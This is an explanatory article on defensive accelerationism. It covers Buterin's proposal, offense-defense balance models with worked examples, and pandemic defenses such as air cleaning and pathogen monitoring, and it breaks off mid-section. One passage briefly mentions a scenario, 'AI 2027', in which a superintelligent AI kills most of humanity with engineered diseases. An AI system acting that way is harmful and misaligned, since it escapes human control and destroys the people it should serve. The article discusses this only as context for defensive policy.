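# Defensive accelerationism: speeding up protective technology, and what it would do to the distribution of power

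## What defensive accelerationism proposes and where it came from

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a strategy in which inventors and funders speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help anyone attack, such as vaccines, indoor air cleaning, secure computers and tools for catching fraud. Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023. He added the condition that this protection should not depend on a government, company or council that everyone else has to trust. The "d" has always stood for several words, and in *d/acc: one year later* (2025) Buterin spelled it out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

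The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount spent on defense. A technology, or a whole world, is defense-favoring when protecting costs less than attacking. Decentralized defense is protection that people or communities can run themselves without a central authority, such as a household air purifier rather than a national missile shield. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older idea of speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones.

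Buterin illustrates the idea with a fictional pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers receive a software update to detect the new virus, and any modern medical facility can make the vaccine within weeks from open-source instructions. Most people do nothing, because filtered air already slows the spread. The outbreak dies out after about 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. The 60% figure is not a forecast, but the story shows what the condition about power means in practice. People own the devices, anyone can read the instructions, and there is no lockdown.

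### The argument of 2023

The proposal grew out of a dispute among technologists. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the benefits of technology and free markets. It opens with the line "We are being lied to" (Hagy, 2023, *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*).

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was already calling for faster technological progress in general. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced the term in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from thermodynamics and describes life as matter that reconfigures itself to extract energy from its environment. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay critical of e/acc, links the movement's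 entry into the mainstream to the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after employees threatened to quit en masse.

Buterin published *My techno-optimism* (2023) on November 27, just after the OpenAI affair. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, read the 10,000-word essay as a response to Andreessen, and much of it is friendly. Buterin points to a century of life-expectancy data in which even the world wars look small beside the upward trend, and concludes that a decade of delay would do great harm. He disagrees with the accelerationists about which technologies to speed up, arguing that some make the world better much more reliably than others and that the pursuit of profit will not select them automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed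 on the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because engineers, companies and governments worked for decades to lower their price.

In a 2024 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Buterin described the drawings that open his essay. In the accelerationist's picture, a bear chases a traveler down a single road toward a bright castle. The pessimist's picture has no bear, and the road leads only to a dark castle. Buterin's own picture has both the bear and a fork in the road, so the traveler must keep moving and choose a path.

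His other disagreement was about who would hold power. He found that e/acc supporters were often enthusiastic about military technology, which he thought required believing that the dominant military power will reliably be on the right side. OpenAI's structure looked no better to him, because five board members had made a major decision on secret information and refused to explain it. He saw the same flaw in many plans for making AI safe, which give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it well. Rulers of large empires used to have limited control because they could not watch everyone, and Buterin fears that AI surveillance will remove that limit.

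Buterin offered nine small online polls as evidence that others share his worry. In every one, a majority preferred to delay highly advanced AI by ten years rather than let a single company, government or international body monopolize it, and in seven the margin was at least two to one. The physicist and writer Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, pointed out that Buterin's followers tend to be people who want alternatives to state-run currency. The polls probably show little more than what that audience thinks.

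The essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed AI up and from people who were frightened of it. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that this was because he took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that a body powerful enough to prevent this might become a world government nobody could escape.

### Differential technology development

The idea of favoring some technologies over others was two decades old by then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that somebody will probably break any ban on a technology that has large commercial value and that many independent countries can develop without rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere, because a single breach would be fatal. People can still control how fast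 technologies arrive and, to some extent, their order. So Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and hastening beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In biology, that meant developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recast this as advice for governments, philanthropic funders and companies. They wanted to bring the idea to policymakers because, as they wrote when announcing the paper, it had been discussed mostly "within a limited community". They distinguish three kinds of risk-reducing technology, and Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a chapter also titled *Differential Technology Development*. Safety technologies modify the hazard itself, such as by adding locks to nuclear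 weapons to block unauthorized use. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the hazard. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

The approach only works if someone can foresee which technologies are risky and change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is the best example of changing when a technology arrives. Sandberg cites a drop of about 20% in the price of a module for every doubling of the total shipped, so early buyers made cheap panels available sooner. Sandbrink and colleagues' paper appeared in a journal two years later under a new name, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

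Another of Sandberg's arguments particularly suits a decentralized strategy. When many independent actors can each release something dangerous, one bad judgment is enough to cause harm. The same logic favors protective projects, because a single funder who sees the value of a useful vaccine platform can pay for it even if most others wrongly turn it down.

Buterin credited this literature, including the 2022 paper, and took from it the principle of favoring protective technologies, but he did not adopt Bostrom's politics. In 2002 Bostrom welcomed advances that helped offense and defense equally if "countries we identify as responsible" made them. He also wanted to pursue surveillance technology vigorously and to keep preemptive force in reserve against states that refused to regulate a world-ending technology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, was struck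 to find surveillance on a list of risk-reducing technologies, since he expects it to increase risk by default. Buterin added the insistence on dispersing power, which rules out much of what Bostrom was ready to accept.

Bostrom, and Sandbrink and colleagues, would slow some technologies and speed up others, whereas Buterin's 2023 essay focused heavily on speeding up. Buterin later conceded that it had offered no specific strategy for slowing anything down, a gap that matters most if very powerful AI is only a few years away. Nielsen's largest worry, which also concerns the limits of speeding up, is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end civilization and are trivial to make once someone knows how. Defensive technology would not be enough against those, and Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy might be to avoid learning the recipe. Nobody knows whether such recipes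 exist, but if they don't, he finds d/acc very sensible.

### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology first into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and then divides each in two.

| Domain | What people are defending against | Examples in Buterin's 2023 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, disaster, broken supply chains | Resilient infrastructure, satellite internet, missile defense |
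| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Vaccines, early detection, cheap tests, better indoor air |
| Cyber | Theft and intrusion, where it is easy to agree who the attacker is | Secure chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs |
| Information | Deception and manipulation, where agreement is harder | Crowd-sourced fact-checks, prediction markets, scam warnings |

The two physical domains differ in scale. In the larger one, he thinks people overrate interceptors and underrate resilience, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from collapsed supply chains rather than the blast and initial radiation. Equipment that lets a town live without long supply chains is also unlikely to be turned into a weapon.

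The line between cyber and information defense depends on how easily reasonable people can agree, in principle, about who the attacker is. Draining a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet falls under cyber defense because nobody seriously disputes who did wrong. Information defense deals with cases like a contested claim about a war, which one reader sees as a lie and another as a correction. Scams fall somewhere in between.

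Buterin considers information defense "inherently more collective" than defenses a person can set up alone, such as a hardened operating system, because no one can check every claim without help. To stay decentralized, information defense has to draw on a large group without appointing a censor. His favorite example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter (now X), which displays a note when users from across the political spectrum approve of it, not just when many users do.

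Buterin admits that the word "defensive" fits some of his examples only loosely. Pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement among people who otherwise disagree, does not protect anyone from an attacker. In 2025 he responded by adding a third dimension to his chart of the domains, running from "survive" to "thrive", and observed that the same tools often serve both ends. Solar panels and batteries keep a town running in an emergency and provide cheap power the rest of the time. The addition makes d/acc a more attractive program but a less specific one, since many useful inventions could now fit on the chart.

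### Three contrasts

The 2025 essay explains d/acc by removing one part at a time and asking what is left.

Without the "defensive" part, d/acc would be a decentralized e/acc, which spreads powerful tools widely regardless of what they do. Buterin notes that some people already call this d/acc and describe their focus as "OFFENSE". This approach might prevent one particular faction from ruling the world, but where attacking is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who offers safety and then stays on top permanently. He therefore argues that power cannot stay dispersed unless defense is easy, and cites Switzerland and the hill peoples of Zomia in Southeast Asia as historical examples.

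Without the condition that it be "decentralized and democratic," defensive accelerationism would allow safety through central control. In the most extreme scenario, everyone would wear a tag that continuously uploads audio and video for machines to interpret. Buterin objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger, and he draws his evidence from Covid. His strongest example is the World Health Organization's slowness to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, because one authority's error affected advice everywhere. He also says that government-funded research may have started the pandemic, though the virus's origin remains unsettled.

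Without "acceleration", the strategy would be to slow technology or economic growth. Buterin argues against a slowdown because it forfeits large benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, citing the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but says it cannot work forever.

The record on bans is more mixed than that last claim suggests. In the long list of attempts Sandberg reviewed, governments largely failed to contain encryption software and recreational drugs but did much better with blinding laser weapons, hostile weather modification and human reproductive cloning. Bans tend to hold when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. Sandberg found no watertight ban, which supports Buterin's claim for technologies where a single breach would be fatal. For other technologies,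 an imperfect ban can still be worth having. Nielsen compares it to the locks on a house, which are useful even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

### How d/acc differs from def/acc and from government programs

In May 2024 Matt Clifford, co-founder of the startup incubator Entrepreneur First, announced a program for founders of defensive technology companies and called the idea def/acc, which is sometimes confused with d/acc. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) contrasts two responses to a dangerous technology: "blunt the spear", by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield", by building better defenses. The program took the second approach and gave founders a stipend for 12 weeks, after which Entrepreneur First could invest $125,000 for 8% of the company and a further $125,000 that would convert into shares later.

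Clifford recommends Buterin's essay and quotes its passage about choosing directions, but his announcement does not repeat the condition about decentralization. Among other questions, he asks founders which technologies could preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI, a question Buterin might also have asked. Another question is which tools governments will need against terrorists with stronger cyber capabilities. Clifford also wants better missile defense, which a state would almost certainly run.

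Buterin too tells developers to "build profitable things". However, the biodefense projects he holds up as models differ from a startup that sells protection as a service, because their funder, Balvi, insists that they be open source. A def/acc company could meet Buterin's standard, but the program's terms don't require it to.

Government resilience programs raise the same issue. Safe Genes, a program of the US military research agency DARPA, has worked on ways to control and reverse gene editing. The National Security Agency, along with Google and others, has worked on encryption that future quantum computers could not break. Both are defensive technologies. Neither agency set out to disperse power, but the results may do so. Once an encryption method is public, people can use it without the agency's permission, whereas a government keeps control of its missile shield or vaccine stockpile.

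Sandberg traces the combination of defensive technology and central authority to the Mohists of China's Warring States period. They tried to make aggressive war impractical by teaching threatened cities how to withstand a siege, and the peaceful order they hoped to protect was authoritarian.

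## What makes a technology favor defense

Proponents of d/acc urge inventors to work on technologies that favor defense, which requires a way to recognize them. Vaccines and bombers are easy to classify, but missile shields and programs that find software flaws are much harder. Most ways of analyzing such cases come from the study of war, where scholars have debated for decades whether technology makes attack or defense easier, and whether that question has an answer.

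### The defense multiplier

By the simplest measure, a technology favors defense to the extent that it raises the defense multiplier, k, which is the number of units of resources an attacker needs to overcome one unit of the defender's. If a country must invest $3 million to defeat a rival that has put $1 million into its defenses, k is 3. The attacker can win while spending less than the defender only when k is below 1.

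Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, used nearly the same definition, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The $3 million example comes from another political scientist, Sean Lynn-Jones, and assumes that the ratio stays at 3 to 1 however much the defender spends, so that an attacker needs at least $6 million to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change as the defender spends more. In symbols, the ratio is k(D) = A(D)/D, where D is the defender's investment and A(D) is the smallest investment that lets the attacker expect a chosen degree of success.

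A value of k means little until someone specifies who is attacking whom, what counts as success, and whether the units are dollars, soldiers or hours of work. Cyberspace has no single k, because stealing one employee's password and shutting down a power grid are different contests. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings of the balance, including how stable relations are, how much damage attacks do, and how difficult or inconvenient each side's work is. These measures can easily give different results.

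### Jervis's two questions

In a security dilemma, one country arms out of fear, which makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of this problem depends on whether defense has the advantage over offense and whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones.

Whether defense has the advantage depends partly on how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. The ratio k is the rival's spending divided by the spending needed to offset it. If k is well above 1, an arms race tends to die down, because each response can be smaller than the buildup that provoked it.

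The other part is whether it is better to strike first or to wait, given the forces already on hand. In 1914 both sides hurried to attack because they believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave first-strike advantage out of their measure, as Glaser and Kaufmann recommended, and k leaves it out too. A technology could therefore score well on k and still make a crisis more dangerous by rewarding surprise attacks.

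Jervis proposed a practical test for telling defensive weapons from offensive ones. A purely defensive weapon keeps an enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications come close, as do early-warning systems and Russia's wide railroad gauge, which made it hard to run supply trains across the border in either direction. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. The test carries over well to some of Buterin's examples. An air purifier is like a fort because it works only where someone has installed it, while a program that finds software flaws can be used on anyone's software.

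The answers combine into four situations:

| | Defensive arms look different from offensive ones | They look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Defense has the advantage | Countries can arm without alarming each other | Arming causes some alarm, but a modest response restores safety |
| Offense has the advantage | Aggression can pay, but peaceful countries can recognize each other and get warning of an attack | Arming for safety looks like preparing for war, and waiting is risky |

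D/acc aims for the top left, but getting partway there may not help. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. A large offensive advantage is worse because war is likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. The worst case is in between, where states need heavy arms to deter each other and the wars that do happen are large. A world where attack starts out easy could therefore get worse for a while as defense improves. This result depends on states deterring each other with arms, so it probably has little relevance to someone who releases a virus anonymously.

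### Why growth on both sides can help attackers first

If a country walls off only half of its border, the wall is worth very little because an attacker can walk around it. If the country pays twice as much and closes the gap, the wall becomes far more than twice as valuable. France fortified part of its eastern border before the Second World War but did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap.

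Garfinkel and Dafoe turn this intuition into a model of an invasion. In one version, an attacker can try to break through a front at any of ten places, and needs more than twice the defender's strength there to succeed. (The military rule of thumb is three to one.) One unit of force is the most troops that can usefully fight in one place. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its troops at a few places.

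If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it against a tenth of a unit, and by their formula 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, the number falls back to 0.8, and with five it falls to zero, because the defender now has half a unit everywhere and the attacker cannot fit in more than twice that. The ratio between the armies stays the same throughout, so growth alone first helps the attacker and then the defender, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

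They give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- Defense wins wherever it is fully in place.
- With enough investment, defenders can be fully in place everywhere.
- Before they reach that level, attackers can find gaps.
- One gap is enough for a meaningful success, and no gaps means no success.

Missile defense probably fails the condition that defenses be in place everywhere. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, then on average two missiles out of ten get past, and twenty out of a hundred. A solid wall of interceptors would stop them all, but the interceptors would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect growth in missile numbers to favor the attacker at every scale. They are less sure about defensive drone swarms, because drones can hover, coordinate, and take on several attackers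 in turn.

This matters for d/acc because a technology that helps both sides equally is not neutral. People usually notice when an invention creates a new kind of conflict, as computers did, or changes an old one, as barbed wire did, but they are less likely to notice when it only lets everyone do more of what they were already doing, as much of automation does.

### A system with 100 flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. In their model, the number of flaws each side finds grows in proportion to its effort until none are left. In the slightly different version worked through here, returns to effort diminish because people searching at random keep running into flaws they have already found.

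If an attacker and a defender each spend effort x on a system with 100 flaws, each independently finds a share 1 − e^(−x) of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, which leaves a share e^(−x) open. The attacker can use the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number 100(1 − e^(−x))e^(−x) on average. The last column gives k if success means expecting one usable flaw.

| Effort by each side (x) | Flaws each side finds | Flaws still open | Flaws the attacker can use | k |
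|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 30 | 70 | 21 | 0.041 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 0.029 |
| 1.4 | 75 | 25 | 19 | 0.030 |
| 2.8 | 94 | 6 | 6 | 0.064 |

The number of usable flaws peaks at 25, when each side finds half, and then falls, which favors defenders who can keep going. But k is far below 1 in every row of the table. Even at the highest effort listed, an attacker who needs only one flaw can expect to find it with about a sixteenth of the defender's effort. In this model, k reaches 1 only when the defender's effort is about 4.6 and roughly 99 of the 100 flaws have been fixed. The trend can therefore favor defense for a long time while attacking still takes much less effort than defending.

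The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws, that all flaws are equally easy to find and equally useful, and that the two searches are independent. It also assumes that both sides put in equal effort and that defenders repair flaws instantly, although organizations often take time to install patches.

Overlap between the flaws each side finds helps the defender. If both sides ran the same tool and it found the same flaws for each, the attacker would have nothing left to use. If developers added flaws faster than anyone removed them, the system might never reach the bottom row. Equal effort may be the shakiest of these assumptions. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that the favorable result requires companies to invest in defense. If attackers raise their effort to 2.8 while the defender stays at 0.35, the attackers have 66 usable flaws instead of 6.

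### Whether technology decides the matter

Some scholars doubt that weapons have much effect on whether attacks succeed. Stephen Biddle argues that how armies use their forces, including cover, dispersal and reserves, explains the results of battles better than their equipment does. The fall of France fits this view. German tanks led the breakthrough in the Ardennes, but a concentrated reserve of French tanks might have cut it off, so tanks could have helped either the attack or the defense. Biddle's work still allows for effects of scale, since a detailed model of ground combat that he and colleagues built in 1991 also predicts that larger forces help the attacker first and the defender later.

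Keir Lieber studied the history of railroads, artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons and concluded that political aims shaped decisions about war far more than the technological balance between offense and defense did.

In 2017, Rebecca Slayton made a related argument about cyberattacks. In her view, the balance between offense and defense depends on the skills of particular organizations, and offense looks strong largely because many defenders manage their systems badly and attackers often have simpler goals. Her main case was Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, which exploited four previously unknown flaws in Windows. Slayton estimated that the attack very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also thought both sides valued the outcome so highly that the costs probably had little influence on their decisions.

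That last point is a problem for k, because making an attack more expensive deters people who care about the expense but may not deter a government or a fanatic willing to pay. A high k still limits how many attacks these attackers can afford, but it does not guarantee safety.

Glaser and Kaufmann argued that an earlier group of critics exaggerated how hard the offense-defense balance is to measure. Their argument is more convincing for one army taking territory from another than for the range of threats d/acc covers. The critics show only that an invention gives defenders an opportunity they may fail to use, not that technology is irrelevant.

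*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that deciding which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the goal is to push toward defense either way. That is sensible for something like a faster repair process, which mostly helps defenders. For tools that both sides will use, the starting level of effort also matters. In the 100-flaw example, doubling everyone's effort from 0.35 makes the system less safe, while doubling it from 1.4 makes it much safer.

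### Tools that serve both sides

Most technologies are dual-use, meaning that people can use them to protect or to harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up attacks. It cites a study suggesting that offense already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

Even a purely protective device can free its owner to attack. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles covering the battlefield. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that Central European countries would rethink their policies once German fortifications kept France out of Germany. A country that could protect its cities from nuclear retaliation might feel able to strike first, which is why some arms controllers opposed missile defenses for cities but accepted them for missile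 fields. When there are several rivals, one country's defenses can change the position of all the others.

Buterin replies in the 2023 essay that the principle is still useful even if its boundaries are blurred. People disagree about whether a tax-funded welfare state increases or reduces freedom, but few conclude that "freedom" is a useless idea. Diplomats made much the same point at disarmament talks between the world wars. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, argued that even without a precise line between offensive and defensive weapons, practical people could see that many weapons fell clearly on one side.

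The reply works against the claim that the distinction is meaningless, because air purifiers really are different from bombers. It helps much less with AI tools, where some of the most important cases are edge cases, and it doesn't stop people from choosing whichever label suits them. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, people respond with roughly 10% changed behavior and 90% new descriptions of what they were already doing. He said that any ideology has this problem, which is true, but the problem is also a good reason to want criteria that a project can fail.

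Buterin is stricter about weapons than the word "defensive" requires. He told 80,000 Hours that someone might start building military technology because of the war in Ukraine and find a year later that a very different war is going on in Gaza. Jervis's distinction supports similar caution because it depends on what else a device lets its owner do.

### Effects that change over time

Jervis describes how the advantage has repeatedly shifted between offense and defense. European fortresses improved faster than the means of destroying them from the twelfth century to the late thirteenth. Firearms undid much of that advantage at the end of the fifteenth, and defense grew stronger again from about 1660 to 1740. People living through such shifts often misjudged them. Before 1914, people expected short wars because Bismarck's had been short, and in 1939 the French and British expected another deadlock.

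Buterin accepts that a technology can play different roles at different times. His best example, from the interview with 80,000 Hours, is an extremely capable, open-source bug finder that everyone has. Developers would run it before releasing their code, so attackers using the same tool would have little left to find. This extends the 100-flaw example beyond its bottom row and also lets defenders search first. It is a reasonable account of where things could end up, but it does not remove the dangerous middle, where old software that nobody maintains would stay. Buterin expects that rapid technological jumps could make the transition rough.

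A more optimistic view is that the balance barely moves in the long run, since rates of death in war have risen and fallen for centuries without a clear trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* grants that the lack of a trend is interesting but objects that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. In the two-state model, wars may be frequent but small where attack is very easy, so deaths may not reflect how strongly the balance favors offense.

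The relative speed of attackers and defenders also matters. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who must get through several layers of defense before someone detects them. The risk of a breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect an intrusion compared with how fast attackers get past each layer. Small changes in that ratio correspond to exponential changes in the number of attacks. It is unclear which side AI will speed up more. Defenders can also slow everything down by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts. A technology that adds such delays can favor defense if they hurt intruders more than ordinary users.

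### Attackers who go around

Even an excellent defense may only send attackers somewhere else. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin put to Buterin a version of this objection raised by the computer scientist Wei Dai. AI could speed up research in every direction at once, and if just one of them favors offense strongly enough, that might be enough to destabilize the world or kill everyone, however strong defenses are elsewhere.

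Buterin answered that domains where defense is strong can compensate for those where it is weak. Cannons made castles obsolete, but it is not clear that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He also argued that fixing computer security would block all AI disasters that involve hacking.

Whether better defense in one domain reduces risk in another depends on how the domains connect. Suppose an attacker has to break into a laboratory's computers and then misuse what it finds there, with a 50% chance of success at each step. The whole attack then has a 25% chance of success. If better computer security cuts the chance of a break-in to 10%, the overall chance falls to 5%, even with no better defense against the second step. Buterin's point about hacking holds because it concerns attacks of this kind.

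Now suppose the attacker can choose between two routes, each with a 50% chance of success. Cutting one route's chance to 10% achieves nothing, because the attacker can take the other and still succeed half the time. For example, secure computers do not protect anyone from a biological virus that a person can make without hacking. The castle example is little comfort either, because societies survived the arrival of cannons and had time to adapt, which they could not do after a catastrophe that ended civilization.

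Strong domains can also help weaker ones by freeing up resources. If computer security becomes cheap, governments and donors can move money and skilled people to biology, but they have to decide to do so.

### Judging a candidate technology

*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) groups the relevant factors for AI under headings that include raw capability, adaptability and social context, and calls for future work to put numbers on them. Until someone does, a funder deciding whether a project favors defense could reasonably ask:

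- Who is attacking, what would count as success, and how does the technology change the cost on each side? If nobody can describe the contest, "defensive" is only a label.
- What happens when the attacker has it too? A purifier does little for someone trying to infect a building's occupants, whereas a flaw finder may be just as useful to a thief.
- Can defenders cover all the gaps, and do so faster than new ones appear? If not, growth on both sides may keep helping the attacker.
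- Will the people who need protection actually use it? They may lack the money or skill, and attackers will not wait for them.
- What does the protected owner become free to do?
- Which route will attackers try next, and is it easier or more destructive than the one this closes?
- How dangerous is the period before the defense is widespread, and can defenders have it first?

The questions leave out Buterin's separate condition about central authority, which a technology can fail even when it protects people very well.

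Indoor air cleaning does well on most of these. It stays where people put it, gives its owner little new power to attack, and works against many airborne diseases even when no one knows which is coming. The main doubt is whether enough buildings will install it. An automated flaw finder is a good candidate if defenders get it early and can repair what it finds, but a poor one if it mainly adds to a list of unfixed flaws. A national missile shield has the weakest case of the three. It may save many lives in an attack, but attackers can overwhelm it with enough missiles, and it may make its owner more willing to start a war.

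## Defending against pandemics and engineered pathogens

Indoor air cleaning is one of the clearest examples of a technology that favors defense, but Buterin does not expect it to stop a pandemic alone. He imagines monitors catching a new disease early, clean air, masks and tests slowing its spread, and a vaccine finally stopping it. Each measure can be fairly weak because their effects multiply.

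### Why partial defenses can stop an outbreak

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out if R stays below 1, so a set of defenses can end an outbreak even if it lets many infections through.

Buterin gives no value of R for his fictional 2042 outbreak. Suppose it starts at 3 and air cleaning prevents 40% of infections, which lowers R to 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Suppose also that 60% of people follow the protocol of masking and staying home, and that this cuts the number of people they infect by 80%. The remaining transmission then falls by 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. This lowers R to 1.8 × 0.52 = 0.94, which is below 1, so the outbreak shrinks.

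| Defenses in place | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Air cleaning only | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Protocol only, 60% of people follow it | 3 × 0.52 | 1.56 |
| Air cleaning and protocol, 50% follow it | 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Air cleaning and protocol, 60% follow it | 3 × 0.6 × 0.52 | 0.94 |

An R of 0.94 is only slightly below 1, so cases would fall slowly. If each round of infection takes five days, new cases would drop by only a little more than half in two months, whereas the outbreak Buterin describes has disappeared by then. A hundredfold drop in that time would require an R of about 0.68, and nearly 80% of people would have to follow the protocol to achieve it.

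The effects multiply because each measure acts on the infections that the others did not prevent. This works only if the measures reach the places where people infect each other. If half of all transmission happened in homes with no filters or masks, R could not fall below 1.5, however clean the air was in schools and offices.

Buterin gives larger estimates in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), his reply to a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills most of humanity with engineered diseases. He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling people when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20, which he says would stop even measles. Textbooks usually estimate that one person with measles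 infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a 20-fold reduction would be enough to stop it, but a 10-fold reduction would not.

### Noticing a new disease

In Buterin's story, wastewater monitoring and open-source analysis of social media caught the two previous potential pandemics early enough to stop them. Sewage is useful to test because people can shed a virus before they feel ill, and one sample covers a whole district. Health agencies in many countries began testing sewage for the coronavirus during Covid, mostly with PCR, which copies a known stretch of genetic material until there is enough to measure.

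PCR cannot find a virus that nobody has sequenced, as Buterin points out in *My response to AI 2027*. To catch a new pathogen, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and pick out what doesn't belong. That takes a lot of sequencing, because nearly everything in sewage comes from harmless microbes, and someone then has to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence might be dangerous.

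The slower a disease spreads, the more warning time a sensitive monitor provides. With five days between rounds of infection, a tenfold rise in cases takes about 10 days at an R of 3 and about 20 days at an R of 1.8. A monitor ten times as sensitive therefore gives about 10 extra days of warning in a city with ordinary air and about 20 in a city with the cleaner air in the example above.

Households cannot run this step, because a city or a utility usually controls the sewers and a laboratory has to pay for regular sequencing. Still, many cities can monitor independently and publish what they find, so a national agency need not be the only source of information. EPIWATCH, which Buterin's fund Balvi has supported, needs even less permission because it looks for signs of outbreaks in public data. In the 2042 story, a prediction market turns scattered evidence into a public estimate, a 60% chance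 of at least 10,000 cases. Such a market could reduce the damage from one slow authority, but traders would still need somebody to collect the samples.

### Clean air in the laboratory

Building managers can replace indoor air with outdoor air, pass it through filters such as high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Conventional germicidal ultraviolet can injure skin and eyes, so installers usually enclose it or aim it above people's heads. Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) has a shorter wavelength, 200 to 235 nanometers, and lamps can shine it into occupied rooms.

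Engineers compare these methods in air changes per hour. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus settles at C = G/(nV), where G is the amount people release each hour, V is the volume of the room and n is the number of air changes per hour, or the equivalent from filters or lamps. Raising n from 1 to 5 cuts the concentration by 80%. Raising it from 5 to 50 removes 90% of what is left, which is another 18% of the original concentration. The formula ignores close contact, in which one person can breathe in another's virus before any device has cleaned the air.

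By this measure the devices perform very well. CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* cites research in which HEPA filters reduced the level of the Covid virus by up to 99%. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, cite an experiment in which far-UVC was equivalent to about 35 to 184 air changes per hour against airborne bacteria. Another team reported the equivalent of 1,480 against a virus in an occupied space. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends five air changes per hour. However, these experiments counted live microbes and did not track whether anyone fell ill.

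### Clean air in occupied buildings

Trials that count infections have been much less encouraging. In *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025) put conventional ultraviolet units in the corridors, lobbies and dining rooms of four Australian care facilities. They divided each facility into two zones and ran the units in one zone at a time for six weeks, followed by a two-week gap, over seven cycles between 2021 and 2023.

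Residents had 248 respiratory infections in the control periods and 227 with the lamps on. The infection rate was 9% lower with the lamps on, but the plausible range ran from 23% lower to 9% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 50% reduction, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Another analysis, using running totals, showed 12.2% fewer infections a week, a statistically significant difference. This result deserves less weight because the team added the analysis after extending the study. The lamps also did not treat the air in residents' bedrooms, where infections could still spread.

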